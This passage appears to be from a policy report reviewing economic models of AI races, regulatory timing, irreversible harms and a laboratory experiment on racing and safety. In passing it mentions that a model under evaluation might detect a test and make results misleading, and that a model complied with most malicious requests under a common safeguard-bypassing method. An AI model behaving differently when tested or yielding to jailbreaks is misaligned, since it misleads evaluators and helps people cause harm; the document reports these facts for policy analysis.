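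### How many rivals, and how much they know

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents an early model of an AI race that predates both OpenAI and Anthropic. In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

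A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. The model also has a measure of enmity, e, which is 0 if a team does not mind a rival's success and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. Lowering safety also adds x to the risk of disaster if the team wins, and with n teams its chance of winning is about 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(e × n), and teams choose full safety if that figure is above 1. More teams therefore mean less safety, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to face the extra risk it takes on.

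The following probabilities of disaster come from the model's formulas, with μ set to 2 and e to 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Reducing enmity lowers the risk. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving the enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. An exception to the pattern in the table occurs when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Extra teams can then make the race safer, because a weak team that has to take risks is less likely to win. When μ is 5 and e is ½, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

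Armstrong and colleagues conclude that knowledge of rivals' progress usually adds to the danger, whereas Fudenberg and Koh mostly recommend transparency. They differ because their models let firms do different things with the information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, so a leader that learns a rival is close behind can only cut its own safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm can see that its rival has slowed down and slow down in response. Regulators would therefore do better to help developers verify each other's restraint than to publish rankings of who is ahead.

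### When rules help and when they harm

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask when a government should interfere with a race. In their model, developers who skip safety work move s times as fast as careful ones, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers tend to copy whichever approach earns more. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put human players into a similar race.

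When the final prize is close and much larger than the income along the way, there are three possibilities:

- If p is below 1 − 1/s, developers as a group gain from skipping safety work, and they skip it.
- If p is above 1 − 1/(3s), they choose safety without any rule.
- Between those values they would all gain from safety, but they skip it anyway.

If skipping safety work makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, rules help when the risk from skipping it is between 33% and 78%. Above 78% they change nothing, and below 33% they slow down work that is worth the risk. With more teams, the range widens until it covers every risk above 33%, because one reckless team is enough to win the race.

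When the prize is far away, developers in the model care more about steady income than about winning. They can then be more careful than is good for them as a group, and regulators who tighten monitoring make this worse.

These results support the critics of hasty regulation, but the model measures welfare as the developers' average earnings, which is why a one-in-three chance of a setback can count as a risk worth taking. If each setback also did outsiders harm worth ten times the prize that the developer expects to win, the lower boundary would fall from 33% to about 3%, and rules would be useful over a much wider range. The chance of being caught doesn't affect either boundary, because losing one round's income hardly matters next to the final prize. For the same reason, a fine set without regard to the size of the prize would have little effect.

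*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises existential risk. Past a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off, presumably because losing the race would be worse still. Mergers can therefore improve welfare, though they also concentrate power over AI in fewer companies.

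Competition can make firms release products too late as well as too early. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that an advantage to releasing first leads to premature release, especially when rivals use similar technology. But a firm may hold its product back to let competitors discover the dangers first. A regulator who assumed that every developer was rushing would misjudge markets where firms wait.

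In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) criticise most race models for assuming that the winner takes everything. Several developers now sell competing models, and one that releases its model a few months late can still make money. If going first earned 4 instead of 8 in the opening game, the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game even without any fear of disaster. But firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models still race when the risk is low, even though they earn profits continuously and there is no finish line.

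Nobody knows how large the prize will be. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition between the United States and China, rejects the idea of a finish line but also expects advantages to compound as AI models help build their successors. If that happens, the winner-takes-all models may become more realistic.

### The race to the top

Competition might also improve safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and attracts staff who care about it. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Companies can also adopt safety methods that their competitors have published.

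Suppose that in the opening game, a developer that goes fast while its rival is careful loses staff and customers worth t to that rival. The fast firm then earns 8 − t and the careful one earns 1 + t. If t is more than 3, being careful is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so good publicity can have the same effect as a fine. But the publicity has to be worth as much to the careful firm as the fine would take from the fast one, and the amount needed rises with the prize for being first.

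Staff and customers can reward only what they can see. They notice a published safety report more easily than a test that a developer quietly shortened, and customers rarely pay to protect strangers. The evidence that these rewards are a strong incentive is Amodei's account of recruiting, which gives no figures, and his company benefits if people believe it.

Amodei also admits that a leading company has the most influence over the others but speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead. He calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". Bad examples can spread too, since some developers' safety frameworks allow them to weaken their safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without similar ones.

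### Competition with China

A national law can bind every developer in one country but not their foreign competitors. In *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, published in Pearls and Irritations, the economist Kenneth Rogoff writes that US technology companies' main argument against regulation is the fear of losing ground to China. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that uneven safety rules could move development to countries with weaker oversight. On this view, the two governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the United States would get the lowest payoff if it regulated and China did not.

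ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) argues that compliance takes engineers and money away from Western companies while China's state-backed firms face no comparable burden at home. It objects to rules that other governments impose on US companies, such as the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Its argument therefore has little bearing on what a safety test in the United States would do.

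Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have required security assessments and registration for public services that can influence opinion. These measures mostly concern content and have produced little public evidence about extreme risks. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers.

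How much a US rule would help China depends on how long it delays US developers. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that US models were at least several months ahead. A requirement to publish test results would use up almost none of that lead. A one-month test before release would use up some of it, though the developer could keep working on its next model during the test. A two-year wait for a licence could use up all of it. A government can also apply its rule to every model sold in the country, wherever the developer trained it, so that foreign firms gain an advantage only in other markets.

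Export controls are another way to protect the lead. Anthropic expects that stricter limits on China's access to advanced chips, together with action against the copying of US models, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites an analysis that puts the computing power of Huawei's 2026 chip output at 4% of Nvidia's. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this strategy some support. When everyone's capability is known, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to full safety. Doubling the lead therefore doubles safety, but if the controls also double the enmity, safety stays the same. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, since they hold back its competitors.

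Rogoff is less confident that any lead would last. He argues that if China can eventually copy or steal every major US breakthrough, a permanent race leads to disaster, and safety will require the kind of cooperation that nuclear arms control needed. Copying also weakens the claim that a US slowdown would let China speed ahead. Developers that learn from US models would have less to learn from, although they could use the time to catch up. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) deny both that the contest is a race and that it is worth running.

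Governments might also limit the race out of self-interest, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues in the case of a moratorium on superintelligence. They would then be in something like an assurance game, and each would need to know what the other was doing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) recommends bringing Chinese experts into existing AI safety forums as an early step, and notes that one country's safety research can make every country's practices safer. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He welcomes a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026. Neither government could use the hotline to verify that the other had slowed down.

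Anthropic believes that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study a pacing strategy in which whoever is behind races until it catches up, and only the leader has a reason to pause. They think their analysis may also apply to the United States and China, which gives a reason to doubt Anthropic's view. A large US lead would then do little to slow China, but it would give the United States time to be careful without falling behind. That is reassuring only if the danger comes from the most advanced models, and a less advanced model can also be dangerous if it complies with malicious requests. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528, a Chinese model, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for US models.

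## Models of whether to regulate now or wait and learn

Even a government with no foreign rivals would have to choose when to act, and so would face Collingridge's dilemma, in which control is easy while little is known about the harms but difficult once they are clear. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that control becomes difficult because people and institutions adjust to the technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it obstruct regulation.

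Whether to regulate now or wait can depend on how much of the harm society could undo later, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a rule passed today imposes a loss of 1 on society and prevents the harm. Without the rule, there is a 20% chance that the technology does harm of 10 over the next year, and society can later undo a share r of that harm. Ignoring any loss from a later rule, the average loss from waiting is 0.2 × 10 × (1 − r), or 2(1 − r). Acting now is better if r is below one half. If r is 0.8, the average loss from waiting is only 0.4, so waiting is better.

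That assumes the government can still act when the year is over. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the industry can block a rule by then, and that a harmful technology would go on to cause another 10 units of harm. This adds 0.2 × 0.4 × 10, or 0.8, to the expected loss from waiting, bringing it to 1.2. Acting now is then better, as it is whenever the chance of a blocked rule is above 30%.

An early rule can also miss its target. If a rule that misses still costs 1 and has no other effect, an early rule is worth passing only if its chance of working is more than 1 divided by the cost of waiting.

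| Share of the harm society can undo | Chance that the industry blocks a later rule | Cost of waiting | Chance of working that an early rule needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0.4 | Not worth it even if certain to work |
| 80% | 40% | 1.2 | 83% |
| None | 0% | 2.0 | 50% |
| None | 40% | 2.8 | 36% |

A poorly targeted rule can therefore be worth the risk when the harm it addresses would be permanent, but even a well-targeted rule may not be worthwhile if society can mostly repair the harm.

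### Learning by waiting

The example assumes that a year of waiting reveals whether the technology is harmful. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model slower learning. Their model economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives at a random time, so each year without one makes the technology look a little safer.

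In the main example, the initial probability that the new technology is dangerous is 20%, and the danger, if there is one, takes 20 years on average to become apparent. After a disaster, every sector would rather go back to the old technology, but each has only a 50% chance of being able to. A sector that can't go back does damage each year worth between one and five times its output. A sector should therefore switch to the new technology only when the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck, and the least dangerous sectors switch first.

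The table gives the best adoption rate under their formula, assuming the old technology improves by 2% a year and no disaster has happened yet.

| Years passed | Remaining chance of danger | Sectors using the new technology, if it improves 2.6% a year | The same, if it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
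| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe. Surprisingly, after the first couple of decades, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly. Damage grows with the technology's abilities, and that growth matters a lot in a sector that can never switch back. At the 4% interest rate in the example, a loss that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year forever is equivalent to losing $71 today. If it grows by 3.8% a year, it is equivalent to losing $500. Faster growth also places more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices a smaller share of them.

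These results depend on damage growing forever because nobody finds a remedy. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that faster adoption can be better if regulation or something else can prevent misuse. In their model, the technology also improves at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it. The model is therefore a more direct argument for limiting where people use AI than for pausing the training of new models.

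Companies that bear only part of the damage switch to the new technology too early. In one version of the example, companies in a sector that does damage worth four times its output bear damage worth only twice its output. With the slower-improving technology, companies would have switched in 92% of sectors after 30 years, when the best share is 29%. They may also switch in the wrong order, because a use such as disinformation on social media can be profitable for the platform and disastrous for democracy. A tax that differs by sector would correct this, but officials may not know enough to set one. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the new technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaving the others free to use it. They prove that some rule of this kind is always better than none, as long as companies bear less than the full damage in every sector.

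### Learning by using

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that people discover most harms by using a technology. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period is proportional to how many people use the technology, so society learns nothing by waiting if nobody uses it.

Suppose that full use of a technology is worth 1 per period but does damage of 10 per period if the technology is harmful. A regulator who puts the chance of harm at 11% expects full use to lose 0.1 per period. If nothing could change that estimate, the regulator would refuse. But full use in the first period shows for certain whether the technology is harmful. If society can then withdraw it, the regulator expects to lose 0.1 in the first period and has an 89% chance of gaining 1 afterwards, for an expected net gain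 of 0.79. The regulator should therefore allow full use at once.

If society can't withdraw the technology, full use loses 0.1 in each period. The best choice is then to allow 45% of full use, which gains 0.1 over the two periods. Limited use gives a fair chance of discovering the harm while leaving less of the economy stuck with the technology.

| First-period use the regulator should allow | If the chance of harm is 9% | If the chance of harm is 11% |
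|---|---|---|
| Nothing to learn | 100% | 0% |
| Learning by use, reversible | 100% | 100% |
| Learning by use, irreversible | 56% | 45% |

When use is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes an optimistic regulator more cautious but a slightly pessimistic one more willing to allow use. A regulator who thought the probability of harm was well above 11% would still refuse to allow it.

The two papers differ on whether learning requires adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it doesn't, mostly for simplicity, and note that early adoption might speed up learning in practice. Gans calls this assumption "lab learning", as if researchers could find the harm before anyone used the product. In his model, the regulator who puts the chance of harm at 11% could have researchers test the technology for one period while everyone else waits. Waiting is then better than limited release if the tests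 would catch more than about 20% of harmful technologies when use is irreversible, or about 90% when it is reversible.

Gans argues that tests work best when a product behaves in the world much as it does in the laboratory, as drugs and building materials often do. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A school trial might show that chatbots make homework hard to mark, for example, but miss new ways of learning that take years to develop. By the same reasoning, researchers can test whether a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen without releasing the model, because the harm from an epidemic is already known, although the results can be misleading if the model detects the test. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption therefore seems to suit dangerous abilities better, and Gans's seems to suit effects on schools, jobs and politics.

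People also learn by building more powerful models, even without selling them. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines this with learning by waiting and concludes that the 2023 call for a pause was probably premature, because stronger models had not done significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The lack of harm is weak evidence for that conclusion, because even if going ahead had carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, the world would have avoided it nine times out of ten.

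A pause can also come too early to be useful. In the model of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), safety knowledge loses value as AI becomes more capable. If it keeps half its value with each step in capability, an eighth is left after three steps. Research on stronger models may also produce more knowledge per month. A later pause can therefore produce more useful knowledge, but society takes the earlier steps without that knowledge. If knowledge keeps its value and research is equally productive at every stage, it is best to do the research before advancing.

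### The industry grows while officials learn

Gans treats reversibility as a property of the technology. Callander (2025) argues in *Regulating AI* that it also depends on politics. If officials learn about harms only as the industry grows, the industry gains political power while they learn. By the time they know which rule they want, they may be unable to pass it. The opening example represents this risk as a 40% chance that the rule is blocked.

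An industry's political power depends on more than its revenue. According to Callander, it depends on how many votes the industry and its suppliers can deliver, where those voters live, how sympathetic the public is to the industry, and how much it can spend. He points to the cryptocurrency industry, which used the enormous market value of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

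Early companies can use the same power against newer ones. They can lobby for technical standards that suit their own methods, and newcomers who expect this have a reason to copy those methods. The first approach to AI might then become permanent even if a safer one exists.

One of Callander's remedies is to give an independent agency the power to regulate AI before anyone knows which rules it should make. He prefers a new agency because industry is less likely to have captured it, and he asks how different finance might look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the abuses of the 2000s. If legislators don't create a new agency, they could name a single existing one, so that companies can't choose the most lenient regulator. His other remedy is to keep the sources of political power in separate firms, so that the companies with the most money aren't also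 the ones with the most jobs and the most popular products.

An early agency can be much cheaper than an early rule. Suppose that in the opening example an agency costs 0.1 and cuts the chance of a blocked rule from 40% to 10%. Waiting then costs 0.7, including the agency, which is less than a rule today (1) or waiting without an agency (1.2). Callander does not estimate how much an agency would help, and he accepts that the industry could capture it. Rules can also become hard to remove, because companies that have paid to comply may want their competitors to pay as well.

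### Why companies keep quiet

Officials could act earlier if companies shared what they know. In *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, Callander and Li (2024) explain why companies often won't. In their model, a regulator must approve or reject an innovation whose quality only the companies know. One company already dominates the market and the others hope to replace it.

The dominant company profits from the status quo, so it never recommends an innovation worse than what exists. But it also keeps quiet about good innovations that would let a competitor replace it. The newcomers earn nothing now, so they recommend any innovation that would win them the market, whether it is safe or harmful. The regulator therefore learns nothing about safety from their recommendations.

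More competition makes this worse. If all the companies have the same chance of making the best new product, the dominant company makes it half of the time against one rival and a tenth of the time against nine. A regulator who is very afraid of harm approves only what the dominant company recommends, and so approves fewer innovations as the number of rivals grows, even though the best new product is likely to be better when there are more rivals. In the 1930s the radio company RCA warned US regulators that FM broadcasts would interfere with existing AM stations and with television. The regulators restricted FM, and the public waited more than a decade for a better technology.

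Like the newcomers, most frontier developers gain when governments approve more powerful AI, so their assurances of safety deserve little weight. A warning from an established company whose business AI threatens could be equally self-serving. In the model, however, regulators cannot verify what companies tell them. A regulator that can run its own tests or inspect the company's results depends much less on anyone's recommendation.

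Callander hopes that a divided AI industry would reveal more about the technology as its members lobbied against each other. But in his model with Li, competition makes companies' advice less useful, which also casts some doubt on his remedies.

### Limits that change as regulators learn

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models how a regulator should act when it doesn't know how much a developer will learn. The developer learns about the technology while developing it, keeps the findings to itself, and is willing to go further than society would like. Steps it has taken can't be undone. The regulator chooses the rule with the best worst-case result.

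Under the best rule, the developer pays a fixed fee to begin and no further tax, but must stop at a hard limit. A tax on each further step could make it give up a good technology too soon. With only a fixed fee, the developer stops before the limit only when its own findings are bad enough to discourage it. Because the developer is more eager to continue than society is, society would want to stop then too.

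The hard limit addresses a danger that Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose the developer continues as long as the technology is at least 60% likely to be safe, while society wants 90%. The estimate starts at 60%, and if the technology is harmful, each step has a one in three chance of revealing it. After one step without bad news, the estimate is 69%. After four it is 88%, and only after five does it pass 90%. The developer never has a reason to stop, so it takes several steps that society would have refused on the same evidence. Without a hard limit, the losses can be enormous, and a tax that rises steadily with each step doesn't solve the problem.

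A fixed limit, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model, would also stop a developer that had found excellent evidence of safety. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that if the regulator learns too, it should raise the limit as the technology looks safer and lower it as the technology looks more dangerous. The limit should depend only on what the regulator itself has learned, since a developer's reassurance might reflect only weak optimism. This differs from approving a product after a trial, because the regulator keeps adjusting the limit while development continues. *Technology Speed Limits* reaches a similar result for rules on the pace of development.

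An adjustable limit requires officials who can understand new evidence and act on it quickly. An agency without them would leave the limit unchanged regardless of the evidence. The rule that best protects society in the worst case may also sacrifice a lot when things go well.

### What delay costs

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares the benefits people forgo by not using advanced AI with the risk of human extinction. In his simplest model, using an advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a yearly risk of killing everyone. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of extinction is then as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and a 2% risk is as bad as losing 12%, so the 10% gain justifies using the AI for another year only in the first case. Jones made up both risks to show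 how much the decision depends on the actual risk, which nobody knows.

His fuller model has a single gamble. If it succeeds, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, and if it fails, everyone dies. The acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption is about equally valuable, society should accept a risk of up to 35%. If the value falls off more steeply, as Jones thinks more plausible, the limit is 4.9% or, with a still steeper fall, 1.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise the 4.9% only to 7.1%, because in that case there is a limit to how much consumption can benefit a person.

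The benefit of living longer has no such ceiling. If AI also halved the death rate, the 4.9% limit would rise to 29%, because people would be risking their lives for the chance to live twice as long.

The model also gives the longest delay worth accepting for a safety improvement. In the version with the 4.9% limit, suppose that AI now carries a 2% risk of extinction that safety research could cut to 1%. If AI would only make people richer, Jones's formulas imply that the improvement is worth waiting about six and a half years for. If AI would also halve the death rate, the improvement is worth waiting just over a year and a half for. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer soon therefore has good reason to be less patient than someone who expects it to make office work cheaper.

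Jones accepts that waiting may be best while there is still a way to reduce the risk. Spending money might achieve some of the same reduction without the wait. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the cases it considers, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

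Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts more weight on the harm of delay. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will eventually die without a great advance in medicine. Counting only the interests of people now alive, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He tends to favour reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, but warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

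Jones's conclusion depends on whose interests count, and he says he has left out other important considerations. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. In his model, giving the future more weight pushes the acceptable risk of extinction towards zero if AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because longer lives mean more people alive in every later period. Jones adds that his method treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, and they would accept less risk.

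These calculations also treat AI as something that society either uses or doesn't. A rule that holds back only the most powerful new models would let people keep using existing ones, so they would miss fewer of AI's benefits. They would also miss far less during a two-month test than during a pause of several years.

### Which harms can society undo?

No single value of r fits AI as a whole. The table gives a rough judgement for several kinds of harm.

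| Harm | How much society can undo | How people are likely to discover it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty or biased software | Most of it, by correcting the product and compensating users | Through use |
| Job losses | Some of it, through benefits and retraining | Through use |
| Weaker learning in schools | Some of it, but pupils don't get the years back | Through years of use |
| Faked historical records | Little, unless someone has kept trusted copies | Through use, perhaps too late |
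| Publication of a dangerous model for anyone to copy | Almost nothing, because copies remain | Through tests before release |
| An engineered epidemic or permanent loss of human control | Almost nothing | Through tests or narrow escapes |

The case for waiting is strong for faulty software, because use reveals the problem fairly quickly and a company that runs its model on its own computers can correct or withdraw it for every customer at once. Advance regulation is easiest to justify for harms such as an engineered epidemic, where use is a terrible way to learn about the danger and even mediocre tests would be better.

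The harms in between are harder to judge. Acemoglu and Lensman suspect that schools may be unable to give up chatbots even after it is clear that they harm learning. A school could ban them from classrooms in a day but would have more trouble keeping them out of homework.

Governments can make some harms easier to undo. Gans suggests storing historical records now with timestamps that nobody can alter, so that later fakes are easy to expose. He also wants public money for types of AI that companies neglect, because regulators can't move an industry to a safer design if nobody has developed one. Collingridge's advice to keep decisions reversible had the same aim. Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that this advice included keeping several technical options open and choosing systems that tolerate mistakes. A system of many small units is also easier to change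 than one with a few very large, expensive units, which is a reason to be cautious about tying essential services to one or two AI companies.

Koh and Sanguanmoo treat all research as irreversible, because people who have learned to build bombs will always know how. But training a powerful AI model still takes a great many advanced chips as well as know-how, so governments that control the chips could limit who builds one long after the method has become public.

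## A laboratory experiment on racing and safety

The race models assume that developers weigh speed against safety consistently and in their own interest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, released in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han observed how people choose between speed and safety when their own pay depends on it. The experiment simplifies the race modelled in *To regulate or not*, which Han co-wrote.

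Before collecting data, the two researchers registered their main predictions. They expected players who faced a higher risk of a setback to play more safely, and a player's general attitude to risk to predict how often that player was unsafe. Neither prediction held. The pattern in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not registered. Such findings deserve less confidence, because anyone who examines data in enough ways will find some pattern by chance.

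### The game

Each player took the role of a company and raced online against one anonymous rival. In every round, the two players simultaneously chose between safe and unsafe development, then saw each other's choice. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. If both chose safe, each earned 1 unit of experimental money. If both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. An unsafe move therefore earned a player 1.4 more than a safe one, whatever the rival did.

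The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race would last nine rounds. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner who was unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk if the maximum was 60%. A player who lost the race faced no risk of a setback.

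The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a race of average length by always making the same choice.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, unsafe play is the better choice, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. The other two rows look like an assurance game, in which playing safe is the better choice if the rival does too. But players can also mix their moves, which makes an always-safe rival easy to exploit even where always playing unsafe is a terrible strategy. A single unsafe move against such a rival is enough to win the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, that move adds only ten percentage points of risk and raises expected earnings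 from 59 to about 99.

### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished the experiment. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people, starting from the second round, when players could first respond to a previous move.

Players chose unsafe development 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. This may be because the gain from a single unsafe move is nearly the same in both cases. Against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe move brings expected earnings to about 103 when the maximum risk is 60% and 99 when it is 90%.

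Before the race, the researchers measured each person's attitude to risk by having them pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. People who picked riskier gambles were slightly less likely to play unsafe, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

After seeing how people in the first two groups behaved, the researchers added the group with a 10% maximum, which played unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups is just statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in the main regressions. The later group also differed in other ways, including its share of South Africans, which was 69%, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that a heavier private penalty makes competitors more careful, and no evidence that raising an already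 heavy penalty does.

Two players who were unsafe at the average rate could expect to earn roughly 45 each with a 60% maximum and 35 with a 90% maximum, compared with 59 if both had always been safe. This fits the claim that competitors can end up taking risks that leave all of them worse off. But the experiment doesn't show that competition caused the risk-taking, because every player had a rival and the same prize to race for. A comparison group playing alone, or for a much smaller prize, would have tested that.

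### Copying a rival and falling behind

The clearest exploratory finding is that players tended to copy each other. Among players who had been safe in the previous round and were about level with their rival, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just been unsafe as when the rival had been safe (coefficient 0.607, odds ratio 1.83). If a player had a 50% chance of going unsafe after a rival's safe move, the chance after an unsafe move would be 65%.

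The link is weaker in the type of regression that the researchers had registered in advance, which allows each pair its own tendency to play unsafe. In that regression, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.3, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Part of the larger figure may therefore reflect differences between pairs. Each move also depends on everything that has happened in the race so far, so Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading even the stronger estimate as the effect of one move on the next.

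If players do copy each other, restraint can spread as well as recklessness, so the researchers recommend transparency, monitoring and credible commitments to safety. But players in the experiment saw every move immediately, while frontier developers can keep unreleased models and shortened tests secret.

The evidence on falling behind is much weaker. When both players were safe in the previous round, each step behind is associated with 34% higher odds of an unsafe choice, in the regression that controls for each player's first move. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real link, is 0.048, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. Without that control, the increase is 27% and is not statistically significant (p = 0.113).

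The relationship also changes direction with what the players have just done, as the coefficients of the first regression show.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe move for each step behind |
|---|---|
| Both safe | +34% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | +8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | −16% |
| Both unsafe | −19% |

Players were unsafe more often than not, so both had just been safe in only a minority of rounds. In a simpler regression that ignores these distinctions, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the paper's title.

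The rules of the game could also produce some of this pattern even if players had no fear of falling behind. A player who was sure to lose could collect the extra 1.4 units for each unsafe move without risking a setback. With a 90% maximum, losing could even be better than tying. Against a rival who was always unsafe, a player who was safe once and unsafe afterwards would finish half a step behind and keep about 17 units, while one who matched the rival throughout could expect only 7. A real developer in second place has no such protection, since its model can still cause an accident.

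The researchers also built a model in which players switch to strategies that earn more. The chance of switching to a strategy that earns d units more is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where β measures how strongly people respond to earnings. With β at 2, a player would almost certainly switch for 30 extra units. At that value, the most successful strategy is to always be unsafe when the maximum risk is below 20%, to start unsafe and then copy the rival between 20% and 60%, and to start safe and then copy the rival above 60%. But the value that best fits the experiment is 0.01, which gives only a 57% chance of switching for 30 extra units. Real players were far less predictable than players following these strategies would be, and the researchers chose the strategies after seeing how people played.

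### Do people who trail take more risks?

Earlier contests suggest that competitors who are behind often take more risk if they have a realistic chance of catching up. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 competitors at major weightlifting championships. Lifters announce each weight before attempting it, so the records show how much risk they meant to take. Athletes in sixth place attempted 1.8 kg more than they would have in first place, about half the usual increase from one stage to the next. Risk-taking declined further down the ranking, and athletes below 17th place took no more risk than the leader.

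Trailing can also make people give up. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), 94 people in 470 races chose how much to spend on research in each round. On a scale from 0 to 2, tied players averaged about 1.7, leaders 1.5 and followers 0.9. People who started ahead won about 95% of the time. But an earlier patent-race experiment, *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), found that leaders invested no more than followers who were close behind. Both experiments measured effort and had no unsafe shortcut, so they don't directly contradict the results of the AI race. They suggest that a follower's response depends on how hard it is to catch up, and an unsafe move in the AI race made that very easy.

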